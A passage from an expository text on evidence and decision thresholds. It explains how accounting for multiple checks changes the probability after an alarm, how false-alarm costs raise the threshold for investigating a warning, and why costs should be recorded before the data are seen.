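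Counting the checks removes much of the problem. An alarm from at least one of the 20 checks, like the single pass among 20 variants, would raise a probability of 0.05 to at most 0.08, which is still below the threshold. If the company overlooked the other 19 checks and treated the alarm as a planned result, it would calculate a probability of 0.46. The same rules of evidence should therefore apply to warnings and reassurances, including the rule about reporting how widely someone searched.

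The threshold allows for some false alarms. When the probability is just above 0.10, about nine investigations in ten will find nothing, but at these costs, finding one hazard justifies all ten. The company can check its probability estimates against its record. If far fewer than one investigation in ten finds a real hazard, it has been overestimating the probabilities.

The objection has more force when false alarms do lasting damage. Staff who have chased many of them may stop taking warnings seriously, so each false alarm can cost more than the investigation. If a false alarm costs two units, the threshold rises to 0.18, and the warning in the example no longer justifies an investigation. Estimates of these costs are rough, and people who already know the result can adjust them to get the decision they want. The company should therefore record the costs and the threshold before it sees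 the data, as it would an endpoint.
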